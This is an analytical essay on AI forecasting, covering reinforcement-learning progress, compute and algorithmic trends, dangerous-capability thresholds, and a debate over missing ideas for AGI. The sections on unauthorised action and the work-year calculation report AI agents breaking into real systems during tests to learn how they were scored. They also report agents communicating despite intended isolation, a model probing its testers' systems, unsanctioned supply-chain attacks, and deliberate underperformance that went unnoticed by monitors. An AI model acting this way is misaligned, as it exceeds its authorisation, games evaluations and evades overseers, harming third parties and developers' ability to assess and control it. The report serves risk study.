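Models can produce some of the missing material. A developer can have a model attempt 100,000 mathematical problems, use a program to pick out the correct solutions, and train the next model on them. Unlike most published work, these solutions include all the reasoning, and a company can make more whenever it has spare compute. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gets around the shortage of text in much the same way.

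Training models to reason has been very productive so far. Epoch AI finds that its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. This was evidently a big advance, one of the further ones that Benson-Tilsen had allowed for.

It is less clear how far reinforcement learning can go. In 2025 Nesov worried that it might mostly bring out abilities a model already had. In one experiment he cites, researchers gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better when given few attempts, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. Longer training did not raise that crossover point and sometimes lowered it. In another experiment,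 only 1,000 worked examples of reasoning brought a model to a similar level without any reinforcement learning. If these results hold generally, the pretrained model's ability sets a ceiling, and reinforcement learning only makes a model reach it more reliably.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because training in the first experiment ran for only 150 to 450 steps. Some of the original models' late successes may also have been luck, since a model that guesses 400 times will sometimes guess correctly. The olympiad proofs of July 2025 left little room for luck, because experts graded the reasoning. The proofs make a low ceiling less likely, though the companies may also have started from better pretrained models. Reliability is also valuable in itself, since outside a test there is often no way to tell which of 400 answers is correct.

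Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI and compute, raises a different doubt, about cost. From OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3, he estimated in 2025 that reinforcement learning would need about a millionfold increase in compute to match the gains that a hundredfold increase in pretraining used to bring. The largest companies could afford a thousandfold increase over DeepSeek-R1, which is only half as many orders of magnitude. Ord also argued that much of the benefit comes from letting models write longer answers, which users have to pay for every time. He expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

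Ord's estimate rests on a few charts for two early reasoning models, and better training methods could change it a lot. Progress on Epoch AI's index hadn't slowed by November 2026, but this doesn't refute him, because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of training and companies could increase it much faster than their total compute. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total, and progress would start to slow then if Ord is right.

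### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ

Estimates of how much further each unit of compute goes every year range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, mainly because they measure different things.

Epoch AI's 3-fold estimate measures how much less compute a newer model needs to predict text as accurately as an older one, so it covers only pretraining. Ho and colleagues get about 6-fold with the method behind Epoch AI's capabilities index. A higher figure is expected because that method uses benchmark scores, which also improve with human feedback and reinforcement learning.

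Estimates of 16-fold to 60-fold measure how fast other models catch up with frontier models. They are based on the least compute that any later model used to match a frontier model's performance, and they leave out the compute used to train the frontier model itself. The later model can learn from the frontier model's answers, and its developers know in advance that the goal is achievable. These estimates are useful for predicting how soon a small company or a criminal group could train a model as good as today's best. They are much less useful for predicting how fast the best models will improve, because a company at the frontier has no better model to copy.

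### A calendar for an equal step

With these rates it is possible to estimate when a second step of the same size would end, provided that both steps use the same measure. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, training compute grew by five to six orders of magnitude. Algorithmic progress of 3-fold a year over 4.75 years adds 2.3, or about two. The whole step was therefore seven to eight orders of magnitude of effective compute. If compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithms keep improving 3-fold, the time needed for another is

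$$\frac{7 \text{ to } 8}{\log_{10} 5 + \log_{10} 3} = \frac{7 \text{ to } 8}{1.18} \approx 6.0 \text{ to } 6.8 \text{ years}$$

This is longer than the first step took, because compute grew nearly 14-fold a year between GPT-1 and GPT-4, from a very small start.

The choice between estimates of algorithmic progress has little effect on how long it would take to repeat the step from GPT-1 to GPT-4, as long as the same estimate is used for both steps. If algorithms improved 6-fold a year between 2018 and 2023 and still do, the first step was 8.7 to 9.7 orders of magnitude, and an equal one takes 5.9 to 6.6 years. Using 60-fold for both periods gives 5.4 to 5.8 years. A common mistake is to use a higher estimate for the second step than for the first. If the first step is kept at seven to eight orders of magnitude, the second appears to take about five years at 6-fold a year and about three at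 60-fold. Only evidence that algorithmic progress has sped up since GPT-4 would justify a much shorter time.

Growth in compute matters more, especially for a step that starts now. The dates below assume 3-fold algorithmic progress unless the table gives a lower rate.

| Growth of compute | Step starting from GPT-4 (March 2023) ends | Step starting in late 2026 ends |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold a year | early 2029 to early 2030 | late 2032 to late 2033 |
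| 4-fold a year, as since GPT-4 | late 2029 to mid-2030 | mid-2033 to mid-2034 |
| Nesov's 2026 forecast, then 1.4-fold a year after 2031 | 2030 to 2031 | about 2035 to 2036 |
| The same, with algorithmic progress at half speed after 2031 | 2030 to 2031 | about 2037 to 2040 |

The last row is there because researchers need compute to test new methods. A commenter on Nesov's 2025 post guessed that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve within two or three years. AI systems that do much of the research could instead speed up algorithmic progress.

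All of these dates are earlier than Nesov's 2050, which is based on compute alone and doesn't count better algorithms. The table leaves out the shortage of text, which would make the dates later, and any gain from reinforcement learning beyond its share of the compute, which would make them earlier.

If the next step comparable to GPT-1 to GPT-4 starts from GPT-4, the slowdown would delay its end by only a year or so, because most of the step would be over before the slowdown begins. If it starts from the models of late 2026, the slowdown falls in the middle of the step and can more than double its length. The step could then take until 2033 or 2040, even if it needs no new ideas beyond the usual supply of better algorithms.

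## Which capabilities count as dangerous, and how far off each is

People use the word "dangerous" for very different abilities, so even a precise measure of progress doesn't show how far AI systems are from being dangerous. Four thresholds cover most of what developers and forecasters mean:

- serious help to attackers, where a system lets people do far more damage than they could without it
- unauthorised action in real systems, where a system does harm outside a test that nobody asked it to do
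- automation of AI research, where a system can do the work of the people who build its successors
- autonomous catastrophe, where AI systems kill people on a vast scale, or take power from them, with no human attacker involved

By late 2026, AI systems had crossed the thresholds for acting without authorisation and, in computer security, for seriously helping attackers. They had not automated AI research. The gap between these systems and ones that could cause a catastrophe autonomously could be anywhere between a third of the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4 and more than twice that gap, depending on what such a catastrophe would require.

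### Attacks on computer systems

OpenAI rates its models' most dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, which has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

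OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra. It concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical, about seven months after it first treated a model as High.

The best evidence comes from a trial described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They monitored it for safety but offered no ideas. Working with up to 64 copies of itself as assistants, Astra developed a working attack in 29 hours on a version that lacked some of the browser's usual protections. It then adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. In a separate trial, it took at most 12 hours to find a way to take full control of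 a well-defended operating system.

Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. These results are somewhat at odds with OpenAI's rating, which depends on well-defended targets. The two organisations may have meant different things by "hardened", or OpenAI may have given Astra more time and computing power. Either way, most attackers don't need to break into the best-defended systems, so a model can give them serious help without reaching Critical.

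The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on something closer to an ordinary attack, using a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that an OpenAI model later finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts.

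The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, and a model started with access to the network and was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside. Mythos Preview at first failed to finish a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but may have finished it soon afterwards. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* gives a second-hand account of AISI's May update, in which Mythos completed the industrial attack in about 3 of 10 attempts and the company attack in 6 of 10.

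These results are a rare test of the forecast in GPT steps. AISI says that two years before its April 2026 evaluation, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, and Mythos Preview completed 73% of them. A 2023 prediction that one more step from GPT-4 would produce a system seriously useful to attackers was right. The advance from GPT-4 to Mythos Preview was about 1.2 times the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by time horizon, and probably less than half the step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 by training compute.

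An attacker also needs access to such a model. OpenAI offers Astra's most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers at first. But anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months on AISI's cyber tests, and the gap has since narrowed. AISI adds that its later comparison ended in February 2026, so it doesn't show whether open models will match the jump that came with Mythos Preview.

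### Biological weapons

Anthropic has separate thresholds for help with known and novel chemical or biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, a model reaches the first threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain and then use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, covers novel weapons, which take rare expertise to develop.

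Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same protections on the basis that it too had CB-1 capabilities. Anthropic also decided that Claude Mythos 5, its strongest model in June 2026, fell short of CB-2. Its *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers Mythos 5, calls that decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It adds that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources.

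The wording of CB-2 matters in a case this close, and Anthropic had changed it shortly before. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new one requires a model to be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that greatly helped a competent team without replacing its best specialist might cross the old threshold and not the new one. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 seems to fit that case.

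Outsiders have limited ways to check such a decision. Anthropic also concluded that Mythos 5.1, released in September, had not reached CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment, found no automated test for this threshold that Anthropic had added since May.

OpenAI draws a similar line. Its High level in biology means meaningful help to novices with known threats, and its Critical level includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI treats Astra as High. On questions about fixing virology experiments, Astra scored 56%, while 36 human experts averaged 22%. It passed none of the four tests for Critical. On one of them, which involves making predictions about harmless engineered viruses, it scored 0.528, just below GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529 and OpenAI's provisional threshold of 0.600. Yet Astra solved more than twice as many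 of Irregular's hacking challenges as Sol did. An improvement in general capability can therefore bring one kind of danger much closer without much changing how far off another is.

Test questions may be a poor guide to what a novice can do in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 people internet access and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

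Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them the goal of each task but gave them no instructions, so they had to work out the methods and choose the right materials from a long list.

The main result was that four of the 77 people with AI completed the three central tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the models seemed to help people get further. Those with AI were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate stages, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. The team later combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

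The models often made basic mistakes, such as giving wrong genetic sequences or recommending the wrong materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source. Yet models of that period were already outscoring experts on biology benchmarks, so the benchmarks made the models look more useful to novices than they were.

The trial can't rule out substantial help, because only nine people finished the central tasks. It also tested models from mid-2025, and by October 2026 nobody had published a comparable trial of later ones. OpenAI describes its High rating for Astra as a precaution that laboratory studies might overturn. Developers are therefore acting as if models can already help novices make known weapons, though the only large experiment found at most a modest benefit from older models.

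### Unauthorised action in real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a test of their hacking ability when, without being told to, they broke into real computer systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI discovered four days later that its agents had probably carried it out.

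Accounts of the motive differ. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes the attack as an attempt to get a solution to the test. METR investigated and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

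On either account, agents with enough skill to break in and a poor grasp of which actions were off limits could carry out the attack without a malicious user or any goal beyond the test. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. That may be true, but it isn't very reassuring, because developers test their models before adding all of those safeguards.

Other developers have had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency reports that Anthropic's Claude models breached three organizations during wrongly configured tests (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). According to The Decoder, a configuration error made a task impossible in one of AISI's own tests, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems.

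Current systems are capable of this kind of harm, but how often they will do it is harder to predict because that depends on their training and safeguards as well as their ability. After the July attack, OpenAI built a simulated test in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, while Astra, which is much better at hacking, never tried it.

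AISI got the opposite ordering in a different simulation, where Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on software that other systems rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. OpenAI modelled its test closely on an incident it already knew about, so AISI's result is probably a better guide to how Astra would behave in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable elsewhere.

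### Automation of AI research

A system crosses this threshold if it can replace the researchers and engineers who develop AI, or dramatically speed up their work. Forecasters treat it as dangerous even if it harms no one directly, because it could shorten the time to every other threshold and leave people little opportunity to respond.

Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research staff, and OpenAI placed Astra below even the High level for self-improvement.

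One way to estimate the remaining distance is to compare models' time horizons with the length of the longest research tasks. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* assumes that research tasks at leading laboratories rarely take a person more than 200 hours. When it was written, the best models had a time horizon of about three hours, so they needed about six doublings to reach 200. With a doubling every three months, they would reach it in early 2027. Faisal reported a time horizon of a working week for Astra and other recent models. If that means 40 hours, 2.3 doublings remain, or about a third of the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4. At his rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach 200 hours in the middle of 2027.

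METR's measure captures the length of tasks and little else. Researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking, and METR's tasks don't test this because the question is already chosen.

Forecasters have also revised the requirement. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had estimated that an AI able to take over coding would need a horizon of three years at an 80% success rate. After seeing what Opus 4.6 could do, he reduced this to one year. Even with no improvement in the models, this change removed 1.6 doublings from the forecast, about a quarter of the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

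### The work-year calculation

Forecasts of an autonomous AI catastrophe rest on much less evidence. In 2025 one forecaster tried to use METR's time horizon to estimate how far off such a catastrophe is. The forecaster defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 100 million people, and excluded cases in which people misuse AI. Causing one would probably take decades or even centuries of skilled human labour. As a deliberately low bound, the forecaster assumed that an AI would need a time horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours.

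The best models then had a horizon of about 2 hours, so it had to grow a thousandfold. The number of doublings needed is

$$n = \log_2 \frac{H}{h}$$

where $H$ is the horizon required and $h$ is the current one. With $H = 2{,}000$ and $h = 2$, this gives about ten doublings. At the rate of one every six months, they would take five years. The forecaster put the chance of reaching a one-year horizon within six months at about 3%, since that would have required progress to become ten times faster.

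Progress has been faster than the calculation assumed, though not ten times faster. Starting from the 16 hours that METR estimated for Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, a work-year is 125 times as long, which is seven doublings. The time they would take depends on the rate:

| Time per doubling | Years for seven doublings | Date reached, counting from March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR's figure since 2024) | 1.7 | late 2027 |
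| 4 months (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 2.3 | mid-2028 |
| 7 months (the older trend, from 2019) | 4.1 | spring 2030 |

If recent models can really do 40-hour tasks, task length still has to grow by a factor of 50, or 5.6 doublings. The same three rates give dates from early 2028 to the end of 2029 if we count from Astra's release in September 2026.

From GPT-2 to GPT-4 the horizon doubled 6.7 times. On this definition of danger, the remaining gap is 0.8 to 1.0 times the size of that earlier step, so the two are comparable. But this result depends on setting the threshold at one work-year (2,000 hours), which the forecaster picked as a round lower bound and which doesn't follow from anything about a catastrophe.

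It would also be very hard to check whether a model had reached such a horizon. METR would need to pay skilled people to spend a year on each of many tasks, and models might well have improved again by the time those people finished.

### Whether a catastrophe needs a year-long task

A commenter on the 2025 calculation argued that it confused the amount of work in a project with the length of its hardest part. AI can already do some tasks that would take a person more than a year, such as writing a billion words of fiction, because the work divides into many small pieces. On the commenter's view, the relevant measure is the length of the longest piece that can't be divided. The commenter doubted that any such piece of a catastrophe would take a year, or even that indivisible year-long tasks exist.

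On that view, the first systems that could reliably do a month's work might be no more limited by task length than people are. The commenter thought it unlikely but possible that a week would be enough. Their example was large, coordinated cyberattacks on the world's critical infrastructure, which would need a vast amount of work but perhaps no single long task.

The events of 2026 give this objection some support. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face and shared what they found, and Astra broke into the browser with dozens of assistants. Testing one agent alone could miss what a large group can do. But dividing a project well also takes skill, and someone has to notice when the parts no longer fit together. An attack lasting days is weak evidence that agents could keep a project coherent for months.

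The opposite objection is that METR's tidy software tasks overstate the models' abilities, because causing a catastrophe would involve dealing with people who react, equipment that breaks and information that is missing or false. The laboratory trial is one example of how much less a model can help with real work than its benchmark scores suggest. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government article on the use of AI in cyber defence, also warns that a high benchmark score may not carry over to practical use.

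OpenAI's figures for its own research suggest how large this correction might be. Its agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of roughly two and a half hours. A work-year is 800 times as long, or 9.6 doublings, which would take 2.4 years at the fastest of the three rates and 5.6 years at the slowest.

The table below expresses both objections in the same unit, the number of doublings needed divided by the 6.7 doublings from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Besides the work-year, it includes a month of work (167 hours) and a century of work (200,000 hours). The century is included because the forecaster thought a catastrophe might take centuries of labour.

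| Longest task a catastrophe requires | From 40 hours | From 16 hours | From 2.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.3 steps | 0.5 steps | 0.9 steps |
| One year | 0.8 steps | 1.0 steps | 1.4 steps |
| One century | 1.8 steps | 2.0 steps | 2.4 steps |

The size of the gap depends more on the task length required than on how current models are measured. Raising the requirement from a month to a century adds about 1.5 steps, while moving from the most generous measurement of current models to the least generous adds about 0.6. If the commenter's lowest figure, one week, is right, models with a 40-hour horizon already meet the task-length requirement. More accurate tests of today's models would narrow the differences between the columns but would not show which row is correct.

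The century row is the least plausible, since almost no human project depends on a single task that long. People finish century-long projects by dividing them and handing them on. A month or a year seems a better guess, but these figures also assume that success half the time is good enough. An AI would need to be much more reliable to carry out a plan with several stages that all had to work. If the horizon at the required reliability were a fifth of the horizon at 50%, every figure in the table would rise by about a third of a step.

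Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the whole table. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they suggest that AI might lack a single human ability, such as good long-term memory, and advance suddenly once a developer supplies it. The 2025 forecaster also acknowledged that mastering week-long tasks might quickly lead to mastering year-long ones. In either case, counting doublings would give too late a date, even if the trend had been steady until then.

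Task length is only one of the obstacles to an AI attack on infrastructure. The commenter also listed limited programming skill, lack of access to enough unmonitored computing power, and alignment, meaning training that leaves an AI unwilling to attempt one. AIs have become far better at programming since then. Access and alignment depend largely on what developers do, so those obstacles need not weaken at the same rate as task length grows.

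The forecaster expected developers to have some warning, because they would probably notice a tenfold increase in the horizon before a thousandfold one. This assumes that a model does its best when tested. OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform when instructed to, without OpenAI's monitors noticing. OpenAI reports no sign that Astra does this without being instructed to. But a developer that relies on tests to judge whether a model is close to a dangerous level needs to be able to detect when the model is hiding its ability.

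## The argument that several basic ideas are still missing

Counting doublings or orders of magnitude makes sense only if today's methods can produce a dangerous system. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who debated short timelines with Abram Demski in 2025, thinks they probably can't. He expects AGI to require several discoveries about how minds work, and he sees no good evidence that researchers have made most of them.

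Benson-Tilsen sets a higher bar for AGI than Aschenbrenner's automated engineer. His earlier essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* describes a system that changes the world the way humanity has, by developing ways to work things out and then designing powerful technology. Such a system could cause a catastrophe on its own. His argument therefore applies to the most distant of the dangers people worry about, but hardly to hacking, where AI systems became dangerous without the missing ideas. He also accepts that a much narrower AI could threaten everyone, for example by finding ways to build things atom by atom.

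### Why missing ideas mean a long forecast

In the debate, Benson-Tilsen reduced his argument to five steps.

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. A computer program doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. Before looking at the evidence, we should therefore expect general intelligence to be a long way off.
3. No strong body of evidence shows that researchers have all or most of the ideas.
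4. Forecasters should therefore admit that they know little about the date, though recent progress should move their estimates somewhat earlier.
5. A forecast made in ignorance covers a long period, so most of its probability falls well beyond the next few years.

His examples of such ideas include search, probability distributions and gradient descent (improving a network through many small adjustments). He thinks they depend largely on a few exceptional thinkers, and that many of the ideas have to come in sequence because each builds on the last. He believes some are still missing, "though not super strongly".

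The word "several" matters a great deal to the forecast. The essay gives AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years, with a median date of about 2075, and calls these numbers rough guesses. Benson-Tilsen suggested modelling the wait with Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for a given number of random events to happen one after another. If $k$ ideas are missing and researchers find them at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance that they have all of them within $t$ years is

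$$P(T \le t) = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}\sum_{n=0}^{k-1}\frac{(\lambda t)^n}{n!}$$

The table below sets the median wait at 50 years in every row and changes only the number of missing ideas.

| Missing ideas | Chance within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 13% | 19% |
| 2 | 1.3% | 4.5% | 9% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 5% |

Benson-Tilsen's estimate of 3% to 10% is consistent with two or three ideas being missing. A single lucky discovery next year would be enough if only one were missing, but closing a gap of three ideas would take three such discoveries in quick succession.

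Steps 4 and 5 are in tension. In the debate, Benson-Tilsen gave less than a 4% chance that what the AI companies are doing leads to AGI by 2030. In the comments below it, he put the overall chance of AGI by then at around 0.5% to 1%. A forecaster who knew little about how many ideas are missing would have to allow that none are. If they gave that a 20% chance, and thought developers would then have an even chance of finishing within five years, their forecast would be at least 10%. To get down to 1%, Benson-Tilsen needs to be fairly confident that important ideas are missing, and he can't justify that confidence by saying that we know little about how many there are.

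Demski's estimate for roughly the same period was 50% to 60% for most of the debate, and he was forecasting superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen mainly objected to this confidence. He said he would also have disagreed with an estimate of 15% but would not have found it strange. In his view, anyone who thinks AGI is more likely than not within five years must believe they have seen something specific about current AI, and he wanted to know what it was.

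### Evolution's search

Benson-Tilsen expects general intelligence to need many ideas partly because of how evolution produced them. Natural selection acts on whole animals over their whole lives, so it can favour a small genetic change that improves a mind only after twenty years of learning, just as it can favour one that speeds up a half-second reaction.

AI researchers get most of their feedback from much shorter tasks. They also test new methods in small training runs, because they can rarely afford large ones, so they mostly notice problems that appear in small runs. Benson-Tilsen concludes that they will make the easiest improvements and produce systems that are strong on short tasks and oddly weak elsewhere. Quick feedback also has advantages, and he expects people to create AGI about a million times faster than evolution produced general intelligence.

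Demski agreed with all of this. The argument fits the evidence that models do much better on tidy tasks than on messy ones. But it is a better guide to which abilities will lag than to how many ideas are missing, since even a simple idea can take a long search to find.

Benson-Tilsen makes a related point against Carl Shulman, who argued that AGI is unusually likely now because companies are increasing computing power by orders of magnitude so quickly. That argument holds only if every necessary input is growing. Benson-Tilsen thinks the number of people doing original thinking about intelligence has grown far less than computing power, because many newcomers to the field apply and scale up existing ideas. Shulman also argued that enough computing power would eventually let researchers run an artificial evolution. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees but expects early attempts to produce nothing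 interesting, because designing a world in which intelligence evolves is itself a hard research problem.

### The missing update

People who talk to a language model for the first time often conclude that it is surprisingly intelligent. Benson-Tilsen thinks this conclusion is reasonable, but that they miss a second one, which he calls the missing update. If a system can hold a conversation and still fail at things any fluent person could do, then conversation requires less general intelligence than everyone had thought.

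An example with made-up numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose someone thinks a machine has a 10% chance of being generally intelligent, and that an intelligent machine is 20 times as likely to talk fluently as an unintelligent one. Hearing the machine talk fluently should raise their estimate to 69%. If an intelligent machine is really only twice as likely to talk fluently, their estimate should rise only to 18%.

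AI researchers have been wrong before about which tasks require general intelligence. A commenter on a 2025 post by Thane Ruthenis, another sceptic, recalled that the writer Douglas Hofstadter once expected good chess to require it, and that Alan Turing expected the same of passing for human in conversation.

Demski largely accepted the point. In 2016 he had given deep learning about an even chance of being the right approach to AGI, and had expected such an AGI to be based on language. He was still surprised when models became fluent without what he called "actual understanding". He thought this could mean either that Benson-Tilsen is right and AGI is far away, or that current models are like the first aeroplanes and the missing understanding will come as the technology matures.

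The missing update is sound, but it only weakens the evidence from fluency and doesn't turn it into evidence for the opposite conclusion. It also becomes less reassuring each time someone uses it, because if conversation, olympiad mathematics and breaking into computers turn out not to need general intelligence, causing a catastrophe might not either.

### The horse-drawn carriage

Benson-Tilsen compared the trend in AI to the history of transport. In his example, the number of horses pulling a carriage doubles from one to two to four to eight, and an observer predicts that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles kept getting more powerful, but only because engineers invented several more technologies. He thinks progress in most fields looks smooth because people find new ideas each time the previous set runs out.

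Demski agreed with the history but thought the choice of method mattered less in AI. He claimed that genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection, do about as well as deep learning given similar effort and computing power, and that older kinds of neural network do about as well as transformers.

The second claim looks doubtful because the transformer made training much more efficient. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, also points out that transformers and an older type of network follow different curves in the scaling laws of Kaplan and colleagues.

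Still, the analogy supports long timelines less than it seems to. Someone who predicted ever more powerful vehicles, without insisting on horses, would have been right. The analogy therefore counts against the claim that today's methods are enough, but not against the claim that AI ability will keep rising at the old rate if new methods keep arriving as often as before. It is also obvious that horses will never pull a skyscraper, whereas nobody knows how much ability an AI would need to be dangerous.

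### Whether the same reasoning would have ruled out bridges

Demski objected that the reasoning in step 2 would once have put bridges far in the future too, since steel never falls into the shape of a bridge by accident. People built bridges because they wanted them and worked on the problem, and AI companies are likewise working on AGI.

Benson-Tilsen conceded that this makes AGI much more likely, and probably sooner. But he argued that predicting the first bridge will be ready within a few years requires knowing what it takes to build it and how much of that is still unsolved. He would want to see a proof of concept for the main elements, and he thought Demski was unclear about whether the 2025 models were one.

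This argument is a good objection to a forecast of 60%, but it only weakly supports a forecast of 1%, because someone who doesn't know what closing the gap requires can't be sure that it is far off.

In his essay, Benson-Tilsen had already considered a version of Demski's view, that AGI could now come at any time because nothing obvious stands in the way. He replied that a bridge doesn't hold weight merely because nothing prevents it. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that animal breeders succeed without understanding genetics. Benson-Tilsen answered that breeders start from animals that evolution has already perfected, whereas AI developers have no comparable stock of minds to select from.

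A trained language model might be such a stock. It has absorbed a great deal of human thinking, and reinforcement learning then selects the reasoning that works. The two men came close to agreeing that their central disagreement was whether this is enough. Demski thinks the essential parts of intelligence are present in the training data, and that the networks companies could soon build can learn them. Benson-Tilsen thinks published text leaves out most of the process of discovery. If he is right, breeding from language models won't work, because they lack the trait developers need.

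### Whether developers can simply keep trying

At an earlier live discussion, an audience member compared Demski's position to a game of whack-a-mole. Benson-Tilsen would name a weakness of language models, Demski would think of a way around it, and another weakness would appear. The audience member concluded that Demski needed a general theory of intelligence to be confident that no more weaknesses would appear.

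Demski replied that this makes AI safety hard, but not capability research. The first safety problem that people miss in a superintelligent system may kill them, whereas a company that fails to improve its model can try again. He added that developers need not fix every weakness, because if models become good enough at programming and long tasks, they can take over much of the research and fix the rest themselves.

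Benson-Tilsen did not think retrying would produce the ideas he had in mind. He thought that most researchers never have one, that only an "epochal genius" has several, and that ten times as much free time would not bring ten times as many. He accepted that automation could speed up the research that matters, but thought it would probably at most double its speed. He also thought the large companies were not doing that research, so it made little difference how fast they worked.

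Demski asked why AI should depend on rare genius when other technical fields don't. In his experience, a programmer can often make an ordinary algorithm 10 or 100 times faster by finding a few things to improve. AI ideas are also comparatively easy to test. He also asked what justified excluding recent AI progress as a guide to future progress.

The record since 2018 supports Demski on this point. Step-by-step reasoning, training on human feedback and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks all made models much more capable, and all built on existing techniques. If the remaining ideas also build on existing techniques, a large industry will probably find them by trial and error.

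But trial and error requires a test that can distinguish better attempts from worse ones. The podcast page *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) opens Ord's list of common forecasting mistakes with the assumption that AI research is just hill-climbing, or making small changes and keeping those that raise a score. The abilities that Benson-Tilsen thinks benchmarks miss take a long time to show, so each retry is slow, and a company may not notice that it has failed. Retries are also limited because investors won't keep paying for ever larger experiments.

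### Whether the missing ability is only the latest gap

Demski's most serious worry was that Benson-Tilsen might be picking whatever models could not yet do and calling it fundamental. He compared this to the "god of the gaps", the habit of crediting God with whatever science has not yet explained.

Their example was an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The model could sometimes write out the function's code, though it had never seen that code. Demski took this as a small sign of creativity. Benson-Tilsen thought the model had only attached a new name to concepts it already had. By contrast, he said, children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is and learn the word afterwards. He calls this having an idea "originarily", whether or not someone else had the idea first.

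Demski had reason to be suspicious, since GPT-3's failure on the Word in Context test had also looked fundamental until a larger model overcame it. "Creativity" is also so vague that it can be redefined endlessly, because almost any discovery can look obvious afterwards.

Benson-Tilsen did protect himself to some extent by committing to predictions. He listed three things that language models probably would not do in the next few years:

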